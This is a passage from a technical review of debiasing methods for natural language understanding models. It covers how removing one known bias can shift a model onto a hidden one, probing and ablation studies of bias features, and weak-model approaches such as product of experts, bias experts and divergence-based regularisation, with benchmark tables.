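The second row corresponds to a challenge set for the targeted bias. The majority vote is correct only when both other cues are right, which happens in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of examples. The debiased model is correct whenever the hidden bias is, which is 85% of the time, so it appears to have gained 17 points.

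In the last row, both bias cues are right in a quarter of the examples, so the vote is correct regardless of the task cue. In half of the examples, one bias cue is right and the other wrong, so the task cue decides the vote and is right 80% of the time. In the remaining quarter, both bias cues are wrong and so is the vote. The vote's accuracy is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 65%. The debiased model follows a random cue and scores 50%.

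The hidden bias multiplies the odds by 5.67 both before and after residual fitting, so the model gives it no more weight than before. But when the hidden bias was wrong, the targeted bias and the task cue could together outweigh it, and the task cue alone cannot. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls this a loss of "accidental support" and gives the exact condition for it. Each cue's strength is the logarithm of its odds multiplier, which is 2.20 for the targeted bias, 1.73 for the hidden bias and 1.39 for the task cue. On examples where only the hidden bias is wrong, the correct label leads by 2.20 + 1.39 − 1.73, or about 1.85. Removing the targeted bias subtracts 2.20, which is more than the lead, so the model now gets these examples wrong.

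The outcome depends on which of the remaining cues is stronger. If the hidden bias were right only 75% of the time, the task cue would determine the model's predictions after residual fitting, and the debiased model would score 80% in every row. Removing both biases would have the same effect. Alavi proves that, in this simple model, removing more biases never lowers accuracy on the worst-off group of examples, although it can lower accuracy on other groups. Removing every bias is also unnecessary if the task cue is stronger than the remaining biases combined.

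Alavi tested this on image classifiers, removing cues by editing the training images instead of by residual fitting. In the simple model, both approaches leave the same weights on the remaining cues. One experiment used photographs of cats and dogs with four planted marks, such as a coloured border, each matching the label 95% of the time. Removing a mark lowered accuracy by 32.7 points on average in groups where that mark had indicated the correct label and a remaining mark indicated the wrong one. Removing all four raised accuracy on the worst group from zero to 70.9%. The effect was smaller in bird photographs with two planted cues, the background and a watermark. Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images with a misleading watermark.

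### Six tasks with two planted biases

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested whether debiased language models switch cues in this way. They built six two-label tasks. Three use pairs of number sequences and ask:

- whether the first number in one sequence is greater than the first in the other;
- whether the sum of the first five numbers is greater;
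- whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13.

The other three use pairs of sentences. They test synonyms and antonyms (lexical inference), combinations of "and" and "or" (logical inference), and pronouns that take common sense to resolve (commonsense inference).

Each dataset has two planted biases. The targeted bias is a token linked to one label. In lexical inference, for example, the word "like" in the template appears with entailment and "love" with non-entailment. The hidden bias is an overlap between the two inputs, such as an added opening phrase that is the same in both sentences for entailment and different for non-entailment. Some examples have neither cue.

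The researchers debiased BERT against the first bias with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation, and averaged the results over five runs. To measure how much the model relied on a cue, they used data where the cue is unrelated to the correct label and counted how often the model's prediction matched the label the cue suggests. A value of 0.5 means the cue has no influence, and 1 means the model always follows it. In the three-cue example, this measure would rise from 0.75 to 1 for the hidden bias.

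The table shows reliance on the hidden bias, followed by accuracy on test examples with neither cue.

| | Standard | Reweighting | Product | Confidence regularisation | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater first number | 0.534 | 0.590 | 0.603 | 0.587 | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Greater sum | 0.606 | 0.904 | 0.627 | 0.563 | 83.0% | 80.8% |
| Divisibility | 0.687 | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.760 | 49.9% | 50.0% |
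| Lexical inference | 0.750 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.825 | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Logical inference | 0.637 | 0.904 | 0.746 | 0.627 | 100.0% | 93.8% |
| Commonsense inference | 0.727 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.652 | 50.2% | 50.6% |

As intended, the product reduced reliance on the targeted bias, from 0.85–0.99 with standard training to 0.48–0.50. But reliance on the hidden bias rose on all six tasks. The increase was from 0.73 to 1.00 on commonsense inference, but only from 0.61 to 0.63 on comparing sums.

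The product and reweighting methods consistently increased reliance on the hidden bias, but confidence regularisation reduced it on three tasks. Ravichander and colleagues' statement that debiasing consistently increases this reliance therefore does not hold for every method. Confidence regularisation also removed less of the targeted bias. On commonsense inference, for example, reliance on the targeted bias was still 0.68.

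In these datasets, unlike in the three-cue example, the task always determines the label. A model that had learned the task perfectly would not need the hidden bias, so the networks must be using it because it is easier to learn. For a network that cannot learn a task, the task cue is no more useful than a random guess, so any hidden bias will outweigh it. This fits the results for divisibility and commonsense inference, where accuracy is at chance and the networks rely entirely on the hidden bias.

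Ease of learning may also explain why reweighting and the product differ so much on sums. With two labels, both methods have the same ideal solution, so the gap between 0.90 and 0.63 must come from limited data or from how the networks learn.

Accuracy on examples with neither cue improved by more than a point only on lexical inference, and even there the debiased model followed the hidden bias whenever it was present. A test set without any known cue can therefore show that a model has learned more of the task, but not that it will use what it learned when a shortcut is available.

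### When there is no other shortcut

A second experiment left out the hidden bias, so a model debiased against the planted token had only the task left to learn. The product again reduced reliance on the token to about 0.5. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 95.2% on comparing first numbers, which shows that removing a shortcut can help a network learn a task it is capable of learning. But accuracy stayed at 50% on divisibility, rose only from 50.3% to 52.8% on commonsense inference, and fell from 85.3% to 69.8% on comparing sums.

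Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing alone cannot teach a model a task that is too hard for it. Their evidence is clearest for the number tasks, which all have 5,000 training examples. The language tasks differ in size as well as difficulty, with 20,000 examples for logical inference and only 2,080 for commonsense inference, so a shortage of data may explain part of the failure. The result is for BERT and does not establish a limit for larger models. The researchers report similar behaviour with DeBERTa-large, a newer network, on the language tasks, but this check is hard to interpret because the plot's labels name the targeted bias while its caption describes the hidden one.

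They also varied the share of wrong labels in lexical inference. As that share grew, standard training and confidence regularisation relied more on the targeted bias, while the product and reweighting relied more on the hidden one. Deleting the biased examples led to the heaviest reliance on the hidden bias. These results matter in practice because crowdsourced datasets contain some wrong or disputed labels.

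Planting biases in a dataset lets researchers measure exactly which cue a model follows, but it also simplifies the problem. The two biases are independent of each other, the main experiments have no wrong labels, and the researchers know exactly what to target. Natural datasets can contain many biases of unknown strength that overlap with one another and with the task. The experiments show that debiasing can move a model from one bias to another, but not how often or how strongly this happens on data such as MNLI. When researchers debiased models against one known MNLI bias and tested them on another, the models usually lost a few points at most.

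### Reading the bias from the model's internal representation

With natural data, one can look inside the model for traces of the bias. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, did this with a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's internal representation:

1. Train BERT on the task, with or without debiasing, and then freeze it.
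2. For each sentence pair, record the vector that BERT passes to its final classification layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to predict from this vector whether the pair has the bias feature, for instance whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half of the pairs have the feature and half do not.
4. Count how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. The probe first learns from 2% of the pairs, and its probabilities are the code for the next batch. It then retrains on everything sent so far, and so on.

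Confident, correct predictions take few bits, so the total is small if the probe learns the feature quickly and well. Guessing takes one bit per pair. Compression is the number of bits needed when guessing divided by the number needed with the probe. It is 1 if the vectors are useless and rises the more easily the probe can read the feature. The overlap test on MNLI has 18,542 training pairs, so a compression of 3.2 means about 5,800 bits and 4.0 means about 4,600. Accuracy alone would not show this difference in how much data the probe needs.

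The table shows compression for BERT before training on the task, after standard training, and after joint training in a product of experts with a bias-only model built for the bias in question. The last column gives accuracy on the matching challenge set, first after standard training and then after joint training. For overlap and subsequences, this accuracy covers only the non-entailed HANS pairs of that type. For negation, the challenge sets are the hard subsets and FEVER-Symmetric. All figures are averages of five runs.

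| | Before training | Standard | Product | Challenge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 38.9 → 65.3 |
| Subsequence, MNLI | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 6.5 → 17.4 |
| Overlap, SNLI | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 48.4 → 65.0 |
| Negation, SNLI | 2.0 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 80.5 → 82.4 |
| Negation, MNLI | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 76.7 → 77.4 |
| Negation, FEVER | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 56.0 → 61.9 |

Standard training already makes the bias features easier to read. Debiasing usually makes them easier still, and stronger debiasing increases the effect. When Mendelson and Belinkov raised the exponent in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, compression rose on both overlap tests. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the measurements on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER, and found that every debiasing method made biases easier to read except the one it proposes, which made them harder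 to read.

Mendelson and Belinkov also argue, on weaker evidence, that the better a method debiases a model's predictions, the more readable the bias becomes. For seven combinations of bias and dataset, they correlated compression with the gain on the challenge set across debiasing methods. Six of the seven correlations are positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, but each uses only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the usual 5% level on its own. On SNLI, confidence regularisation and one version of focal loss improved HANS scores while making overlap slightly harder to read than in the standard model.

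The exception is negation on MNLI, with a correlation of −0.26. Debiasing made negation easier for a probe to read there, raising compression from 2.4 to between 2.6 and 2.9 depending on the method, but accuracy on the hard subset barely moved and sometimes fell. How easily a probe can read a bias can therefore change without a matching change in how well the model resists it.

The study does not establish why debiased models often score higher, but two features of the method suggest an explanation. A main model can overcompensate only if it detects the bias feature. Debiasing also gives more weight to examples such as non-entailed pairs with high overlap, and a network must recognise the overlap to learn to treat these pairs differently. For nine general properties of a sentence, such as its tense and the number of its subject, compression was mostly close to the standard model's, so debiasing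 did not make all information easier to extract.

The main objection to the probing results is that a model can encode a feature without using it. A probe shows that a linear classifier can find the feature in the vector, but the model's own final layer may give it no weight. Ravichander and colleagues measure predictions instead for this reason. Mendelson and Belinkov also acknowledge that encoding a feature isn't a fault in itself, since the task may need it.

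*UNMASK* gives another example of the damage from erasing such features. It tested LEACE, which removes all linearly readable information about chosen features from a representation. LEACE lowered accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points when applied to the overlap and negation features that BERT used. BERT then rejected more of the non-entailed HANS pairs, but its accuracy on the entailed ones fell to 72%, compared with over 97% for the other methods.

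Probes have been more informative about social prejudice. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov, 2022) measured how easily a probe could extract gender bias from models debiased during fine-tuning. This measure was a better indicator of debiasing than an adapted version of WEAT, a standard test of associations between word vectors, and it also revealed cases where the debiasing was only superficial.

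### Switching off the parts that process a cue

More recent work disables parts of a network to test directly whether it uses a feature. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut in film reviews by linking actors' names to the sentiment label. They traced the shortcut's effect to specific attention heads, the components of a language model that move information between words. These heads push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. Switching them off reduces the model's use of the shortcut.

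*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) examines how distracting cues in physics problems change a Qwen language model's confidence. Disabling four attention heads in one layer more than reversed the effect of one type of cue, and a single head accounted for almost all of this. Disabling the heads left accuracy on other problems about the same, and random disturbances of equal size had almost no effect. The heads also mattered for a second type of cue, but much less for a third.

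The study also compared these heads with a linear probe. The probe's directions for the first two types of cue were almost unrelated (cosine similarity 0.018), although the same heads affected both. A probe can thus make two cues look separate when the model processes them with shared components.

Neither study examined a model trained by residual fitting, so it is unclear whether residual fitting stops such heads from responding to the cue or leaves them active and cancels their effect in later layers. Disabling the same heads before and after debiasing would help to answer this. If later layers cancel the effect, disabling the heads in the debiased model should push its predictions against the cue.

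### Measuring reliance from predictions

According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), researchers usually judge a debiasing method by the model's accuracy on data without the shortcut, and only sometimes compare how much the model relies on the shortcut before and after debiasing. Several ways of making this comparison need only the model's predictions.

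**Agreement with the bias-only model** is the share of examples on which both models choose the same label. The baseline for comparison is the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce. For two balanced labels and models with accuracies a and b whose errors are unrelated, this is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). In the three-cue example, on data like the training data, the standard model agrees with the bias-only model on 90.5% of examples, about 5 points more than this formula gives. The debiased model agrees on 78%, exactly what the formula gives for a model that ignores the targeted cue.

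**Correlation between losses** uses more information than the chosen label alone. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues computed the cross-entropy of the main model and the bias-only model on each example and correlated the two. A high correlation means the same examples are easy or hard for both models. Both the product and focal loss lowered the correlation compared with standard training. Of the two, the product had the lower correlation and higher accuracy on MNLI's hard subset, while focal loss had the lower correlation and higher accuracy on HANS.

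Neither measure detects a bias that the bias-only model misses. In the three-cue example, the correlation with the targeted bias's losses falls from 0.57 to exactly zero, while the main model comes to rely entirely on the hidden bias. One can check for a suspected hidden bias by training a second bias-only model on it, leaving that model out of the debiasing, and measuring the main model's agreement and correlation with it before and after debiasing. In the example, agreement with the hidden bias rises from 87.5% to 100%.

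Both measures can also overstate how much the main model relies on the cue. Some examples may be hard for both the bias-only model and the main model for reasons unrelated to the cue, such as a wrong label, which produces a correlation even if the main model ignores the cue.

**Removing the cue from the input** is a more direct test. In *UNMASK*, a language model rewrites sentence pairs to remove the cue without changing the correct label, and a second language model checks the label. *UNMASK* measures the cue's effect as the drop in the classifier's probability for the label the cue suggests. With standard training, removing overlap features lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by about 8 points.

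Training BERT in a product of experts reduced the average effect by 51.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points over three runs. Retraining on data with balanced groups reduced it by 60% to 62%. Product-of-experts training therefore seems to leave about half the original effect, even though it raised HANS accuracy by more than 11 points. The exact share is uncertain because an edit often removes several cues at once and may change other properties of the sentence. A human reviewer also found that 5 of 50 edited inference pairs did not clearly keep their label.

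A smaller effect does not guarantee a better model. The largest reduction, 62.3%, came from retraining only BERT's final layer on balanced groups, but this retraining lowered the model's MNLI score by 3.4 points and did not make it more robust.

**Comparing error rates** requires no edited inputs. *UNMASK* counts how often the model chooses the label a cue points to when that label is wrong, and compares this rate between examples with and without the cue. For negation, this means checking whether the model wrongly predicts contradiction more often when the hypothesis contains a word such as "not". A difference suggests reliance but doesn't prove it, because examples with the cue may be harder for other reasons. The edited inputs can then test the cues that show a difference.

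A cue that is strong in the data may have little effect on the model. Tests with edited inputs indicated that BERT used three rare cues for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, such as "there" or "is" in the premise together with "no" in the hypothesis. Because models can differ in this way, it is worth measuring reliance in the network one plans to debias.

In all these tests, changes in the model's scores are more informative than changes in its chosen label. Under the majority vote in the three-cue example, reversing the targeted bias changes the prediction only if the other two cues disagree, which happens in 29% of training examples. With more cues, the label changes even less often. When Alavi planted eight marks in the images of cats and dogs, randomising one mark at a time rarely changed the predicted label, because the other marks outweighed it. A test based on changed labels found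 none of the marks in three of five runs, whereas a test based on changed scores found all of them.

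## Debiasing when the bias cannot be named in advance

All the bias-only models described so far need someone to choose their features, and the main model can shift to a bias that those features don't capture. One alternative keeps residual fitting but gives the bias-only model the whole input. Researchers deliberately keep this model weak and treat whatever it learns as the bias. They assume that biases are simple patterns, which a weak model learns first, and that learning the task itself takes more data or a larger network. In 2020, three groups each found a different way to keep the model weak.

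### A model trained on very few examples

In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) train the bias-only model on very little data, on the assumption that models learn biases early. They first tested this assumption by planting a bias in MNLI. They added a number to the hypothesis in 30% of the training pairs, and in 60% to 90% of those pairs the number matched the correct label. Early in training, BERT labelled nearly 100% of test pairs correctly when the number was right and almost none when it was wrong, so it had learned to use the number before it learned much else.

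A copy of BERT saved at that stage makes hesitant predictions, mostly with about 40% confidence. The researchers therefore train a fresh copy on a small random sample, using 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, or 500 examples and four passes for QQP. This copy then predicts the labels of the remaining training examples. It was not trained on them, so it cannot have memorised their labels.

They choose the sample size and number of passes without a challenge set, so that the weak model labels 60% to 70% of the unseen examples correctly and makes more than 90% of its predictions with confidence above 0.9. A model that meets these criteria is badly calibrated. Its average confidence is at least 84%, which is at least 14 points above its accuracy. The largest calibration error that Xiong and colleagues measured was 9.8 points. The weak model's overconfidence should lower the main model's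 in-distribution accuracy.

To limit that loss, Utama and colleagues weaken the discount during training, which they call annealing. They steadily lower the exponent on the bias-only probabilities from 1 to 0.8. In a test on QQP, lowering it to 0 brought the model's results back to those of standard training.

The table gives accuracy on HANS, then on MNLI, with BERT as the main model. With standard training, BERT scores 61.5 on HANS and 84.5 on MNLI. The figures for named features come from earlier papers.

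| | Named overlap features | Weak model | Weak model, annealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 69.2 / 83.5 | 68.6 / 81.4 | 69.7 / 82.3 |
| Product | 67.9 / 83.0 | 68.5 / 80.7 | 66.8 / 81.9 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1 / 84.3 | 67.7 / 83.9 | 67.1 / 84.3 |

On HANS, debiasing with the weak model works about as well as debiasing with features designed to capture word overlap. On MNLI, it loses up to 2.3 points more than debiasing with those features, and annealing recovers part of this loss. The loss is larger on QQP, where debiasing with the weak model and product of experts lowered the F1 score for duplicates from 87.9 to 77.4, compared with 84.3 when the named features were used.

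The study also reports similar gains on FEVER-Symmetric, but one of its comparisons is unreliable. It compares a baseline of 63.1% with the 66.2% that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported for the named-feature product. Their own baseline was 56.5%, so the 63.1% and 66.2% probably come from different versions of the test.

### A small model trained on all the data

Sanh and colleagues limit the size of the network instead. Their weak model is a BERT with two layers and 4 million parameters, compared with 110 million for the main model. They train the weak model on the whole training set, and it labels 67% of MNLI correctly.

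The researchers examined the 1,000 training examples on which the small network was most confidently wrong to see what it had learned. It had predicted contradiction for 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation in the hypothesis. It had predicted entailment for 51%, and most of these pairs shared at least five words. They also noticed that words such as "dull" and "boring" often led it to predict contradiction. The researchers had not built negation or overlap into the model, so this is good evidence that a small network learns both. However, the study gives no comparable figures for other examples, and long sentences often share five words.

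Training in a product with this weak model raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.8%, slightly above the 67.9% achieved in 2019 with named overlap features. It did not help against hypothesis-only bias. Accuracy on MNLI's hard subset was 76.5%, compared with 77.0% for standard training, and adding standard cross-entropy to the loss raised it only to 77.6%.

On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 60.0%. Debiasing with a claim-only model, which is built for the bias this test targets, raised accuracy by 9.8 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments and by 5.5 points in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

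### A small and a large model trained together

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer first tried the method from their 2019 paper, *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, with a smaller network in place of the bias-only model. The results were always poor and sometimes close to chance. In *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), they suspect that the smaller networks had learned far more than the bias. They had picked networks that do well on their own, whereas Sanh and colleagues used a very weak one.

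Their solution is to train both networks at once and push them to learn different things. The derivation of residual fitting assumes that the bias features and the other features are independent given the label, and concludes that their predictions can be multiplied. Clark and colleagues use the same rule in reverse. They force the two networks' predictions to combine by multiplication, so the combination fits well only if what the networks learn is independent given the label. For each batch of examples:

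1. Each network produces one score per label.
2. A small linear classifier learns to predict the label as well as possible from the small network's scores, and another does the same for the large network.
3. The method multiplies the two classifiers' predictions and corrects for the overall frequency of each label.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the loss of this combination plus 0.2 times the small network's own loss.

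If both networks detect the word "not", both classifiers use it fully and their combined prediction counts it twice. This raises the loss, so one of the networks has to drop the cue. The small network is more likely to keep a simple cue because of its extra loss term. Only the large network makes predictions at test time.

The table shows accuracy on the challenge set, then in-distribution accuracy, averaged over ten runs. The hand-built model for both MNLI tests uses only the hypothesis. The last row uses photos of animals against misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land.

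| | Standard training | Joint training | Hand-built bias-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP | 57.7 / 77.0 | 68.4 / 74.0 | 70.3 / 70.8 |
| MNLI hard subset | 75.6 / 84.3 | 77.6 / 83.3 | 79.8 / 76.9 |
| HANS | 61.0 / 84.3 | 64.4 / 83.3 | 62.2 / 76.9 |
| Animals | 78.4 / 90.7 | 80.0 / 90.1 | 87.7 / 78.4 |

Joint training improves all four challenge scores. The hand-built model does better on the three tests for the bias it was built to capture, but lowers in-distribution accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Joint training does better on HANS, which tests a different bias, but stays below the 67.9% the group had reached with overlap features.

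Step 2 matters most on VQA-CP. Without it, accuracy drops from 66.1% to 37.3%, well below the accuracy of standard training. Both figures leave out a correction described below. Step 2 adds only 0.2 to 0.3 points on MNLI's hard subset and HANS, and it lowers accuracy by a point on the animal photographs.

The method still needs a suitable small network. When Clark and colleagues used the same architecture for both networks, the results were often worse than with standard training. On MNLI, a small model built on BERT's third or sixth layer also did not improve results, so they had to use a bag-of-words network. They chose the weight of 0.2 using development data with the same shift as the test sets, but a single value worked for every dataset.

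### Easy patterns that are valid

A weak model also learns simple patterns that are part of the task. For example, a question beginning with "How many" calls for a number, whatever the image shows. If the small network learns this rule, the large one gets less training signal to learn it. Clark and colleagues correct for this by ruling out answers to which the small network gives a very low probability, so the large network chooses only among the rest. This raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 66.1% to the 68.4% in the table.

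The two-cue example shows how much harm can result when the weak model learns a valid pattern. In that example, the bias cue has odds of 9 to 1 and the task cue has odds of 4 to 1. Suppose the weak model learns the bias cue exactly and also gives the task cue odds of 2 to 1. Residual fitting divides out the weak model's odds, which leaves the main model with odds of 2 to 1 for the task cue. The main model is then less confident than it should be, but it makes the same choices as it would with the full 4 to 1. If the weak model learns the task cue fully, the main model is left with even odds and has to guess. If the weak model is overconfident and gives the task cue odds of 6 to 1, the remaining odds are 2 to 3, so the main model predicts against the task cue and its accuracy is 20%.

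Sanh and colleagues observed this kind of reversal when they used larger weak models. When the weak model had 41 million parameters, the main model correctly labelled 97% of the non-entailed HANS pairs, but only 3% of the entailed pairs and 28% of MNLI examples.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared a normally trained BERT with each of two bias-only models, the 4-million-parameter BERT and one that reads only the hypothesis or claim. For every example that both models in a pair labelled correctly, they removed one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. If removing the same words affected both models' scores, they counted the two as handling the example in the same way.

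On MNLI, BERT relied on clearly different words from the bias-only model in 32% of these examples, whichever bias-only model was used. On FEVER, the share was about a third for the claim-only model and close to half for the small BERT. In one MNLI pair, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mainly because of "never", while BERT used the phrase "never worked" together with "worked" in the premise. Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that discounting such examples wastes training data.

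Two people checked 1,000 of these comparisons and mostly agreed with the automatic measure. But they judged from the same word-removal scores, so their agreement supports the cut-off between "same" and "different" rather than the scores. As Amirkhani and Pilehvar acknowledge, a main model that uses different words may just be using a different bias. Their study also did not train a debiased model, so it shows that the weak model misjudges many examples but not how much this harms debiasing.

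### Binary classifiers that learn less of the task

In *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023) try to make the weak model learn more of the bias and less of the task. They noticed that a three-label classifier learns biased examples more slowly and counterexamples faster than a yes-or-no classifier does, both of which are unhelpful in a bias-only model.

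They therefore train a small yes-or-no classifier, called a bias expert, for each label. The expert for contradiction, for instance, separates contradictions from all other pairs. An ordinary small model first estimates how easy each example is. The contradiction expert gives more weight to easy contradictions and to difficult examples of the other two labels, which steers it towards cues for contradiction and away from cues for entailment. Softmax turns the three experts' scores into bias-only probabilities, and the main model trains with the usual product plus some standard cross-entropy.

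| | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 63.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Product with one small model | 83.3 | 67.9 | 84.8 | 65.7 | 88.0 | 46.4 |
| Product with bias experts | 82.7 | 72.6 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 58.1 |

The bias experts raise all three challenge scores further, including HANS by 4.7 points. Yes-or-no training alone gains 2.1 points and the extra weighting alone gains 0.6, so the two together gain more than their separate gains combined. Stopping the experts' training early reduces the discount. The bias experts still reach 71.0% on HANS when their MNLI accuracy is 83.3%, the same as that of the product with one small model.

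Most of the improvement on non-entailed HANS pairs is in the type that only shares words, where accuracy rose from 66.0% to 83.7%. But the 66.0% is an average of six runs with a standard deviation of 20 points, so chance alone could move that average by eight points or more. Jeon and colleagues use a different weighting strength for each dataset and leave to future work how to choose it without information about the bias.

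### Using word attributions to decide how much to discount

*Guide the Learner* builds directly on Amirkhani and Pilehvar's finding. It discounts an example fully only if the main model and the bias-only model rely on similar words. For each word, it multiplies the word's vector by the gradient of the predicted label's score, and takes the size of the result as the word's importance. The cosine similarity ρ between the two models' lists of importances lies between 0 and 1. The loss for an example is then

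loss = r · (product loss) + (1 − r) · (standard loss), with r = ρ^(C_y)

where C_y is the combined probability of the correct label. (This is the version for MNLI. Two further settings, both equal to 1 there, adjust the exponent and the weight of the second term.) If both models favour the correct label, C_y is close to 1 and r is close to ρ. The example then gets mostly the standard loss if the models use different words, and mostly the product loss if they use the same ones. If the bias-only model is confidently wrong, C_y is close to 0, r is close to 1, and the product emphasises the example as usual.

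The researchers reran the older methods from their published code instead of copying the reported scores, after finding large discrepancies between the two. On MNLI, with the 4-million-parameter BERT as the bias-only model, the results over six runs were:

| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 | 62.9 |
| Plain product | 81.1 | 68.0 |
| Product plus standard cross-entropy | 83.3 | 66.6 |
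| Product guided by attributions | 82.8 | 68.1 |

Attributions thus recover 1.7 of the 3.6 points that the plain product loses on MNLI, without lowering accuracy on HANS. On FEVER, where the bias-only model takes only the claim as input, accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric was 67.0% with attributions and 65.2% with a fixed mixture of the two losses. The standard deviations are about two points, so this difference could be due to chance.

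### Masking words instead of discounting examples

A 2025 method, divergence-based regularisation, drops the product altogether. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, discourage the main model from depending on a few words in each example:

1. Train BERT in the standard way, and use its gradients to find the three words in each example that contribute most to the correct label.
2. Train a small network to predict the label from those three words alone. The more uneven its probabilities, the more likely the example is to contain a shortcut.
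3. Train the main model with standard cross-entropy, and in each pass mask the three words with that likelihood.
4. Add a penalty for any difference between the main model's predictions with and without the masked words. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between two probability distributions.

With BERT, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.6% on HANS, from 77.0% to 78.8% on MNLI's hard subset, and from 33.5% to 41.8% on PAWS. On the two versions of FEVER-Symmetric, it rose from 55.1% to 59.2% and from 63.1% to 66.4%. Accuracy stayed at 84.5% on MNLI and rose slightly on FEVER. Bias experts score higher on the challenge sets that both studies used, but divergence-based regularisation keeps more in-distribution accuracy. Masking the words in every example was worse on every test.

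Two details weaken these results. First, Li and colleagues trained the debiased model for 12 passes over the data but do not say how long they trained the baseline. Tu and colleagues found that longer standard training alone improves HANS scores. Second, the small network in step 2 labels 97% of MNLI pairs correctly from three words, while BERT reaches only 84.5% with the full sentences. The pairs come from the training set, and BERT had already been trained on their labels when it selected the words. The selection therefore probably leaked the labels, and if so, the network's confidence is a poor indicator of which examples contain shortcuts.

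### Work from 2026

Weak models are still used to detect bias in image data. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) searches a trained network for less biased subnetworks. In one experiment, it detects the bias with a model trained for a single pass over BiasedMNIST, a set of coloured digits in which the colour usually indicates the digit. When the colour matched the digit in 99.7% of the training images, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 90.4%. This is a favourable case, because colour is far easier to learn than a digit's shape.

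*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) uses singular value decomposition to split the change that fine-tuning made to a language model's weights into components, then keeps only the largest. This requires neither a weak model nor retraining. The idea is that the large components mostly reflect the task and the small ones mostly reflect shortcuts. For each of three instruction-tuned models and every dataset tested, the method narrowed the gap that the study uses to measure shortcut reliance, and accuracy fell by less than two points. But if the model learned only the shortcut from fine-tuning, removing components merely returns it to its original state.

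*UNMASK* returns to named features but names them automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data, and edited examples then show which patterns the classifier uses. On MNLI, this process rediscovered word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT used nine of the ten patterns it selected, and RoBERTa used six.

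The edits can also help distinguish a valid easy pattern from a bias. In each of two sets of film reviews, the statistical tests selected ten words or phrases that strongly predicted the label. Removing them while preserving the sentiment lowered the classifier's probability for that label by less than a percentage point on average. These words were a valid part of the task, and a weak model trained on the same reviews would very likely have learned them.

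*UNMASK* compares its method with Just Train Twice, which names no bias and gives extra weight to the examples that a normally trained model gets wrong. Using Just Train Twice on MNLI lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%, while a product with the discovered features left it at 80.2%. On a dataset of toxic comments, however, the product was less accurate on the worst-off group with the discovered features (66.0%) than with ten words picked by simple statistics (69.3%). *UNMASK* also can't find biases that are hard to express as a true-or-false test on the text, such as topic or style.

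### Choosing between named features and a weak model

The main argument for a weak model is that it can cover several biases at once. Utama and colleagues tested whether this helps on other datasets, without tuning on any of them. They trained BERT on MNLI with confidence regularisation and compared its accuracy with that of standard training:

| | SICK | RTE | GLUE diagnostic set | SciTail | Average |
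|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named overlap features | +1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 | +0.4 |
| Weak model | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.1 |

The weak model gains on all four datasets, which no named-feature product achieved in the untuned tests by Liu, Zheng and colleagues. But its average advantage over named features is only 0.7 points, and the study reports neither the spread between runs nor any such test for the product.

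Results for the product are more mixed. When Sanh and colleagues trained on SNLI, debiasing with their weak model raised BERT's accuracy on SciTail from 69.7% to 74.1% but lowered it on the GLUE diagnostic set from 55.3% to 49.3%. They also selected models on each target dataset, which favors these figures. Accuracy on SNLI's hard subset fell from 81.2% to 78.1%, whereas debiasing with a hypothesis-only model raised it by 1.6 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments.

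A well-understood bias is therefore better handled with named features. In *Guide the Learner*'s experiments on FEVER, replacing the small BERT with a claim-only model raised accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 62.6% to 65.2%, a larger gain than the attributions produced. Named features also give more control, because adding or removing one has roughly predictable effects. With a weak model, one can only vary its size, its data or the strength of the discount, and each change affects every pattern the model has learned. Cheng and colleagues found that the product with a weak model was particularly sensitive to network size and the random seed.

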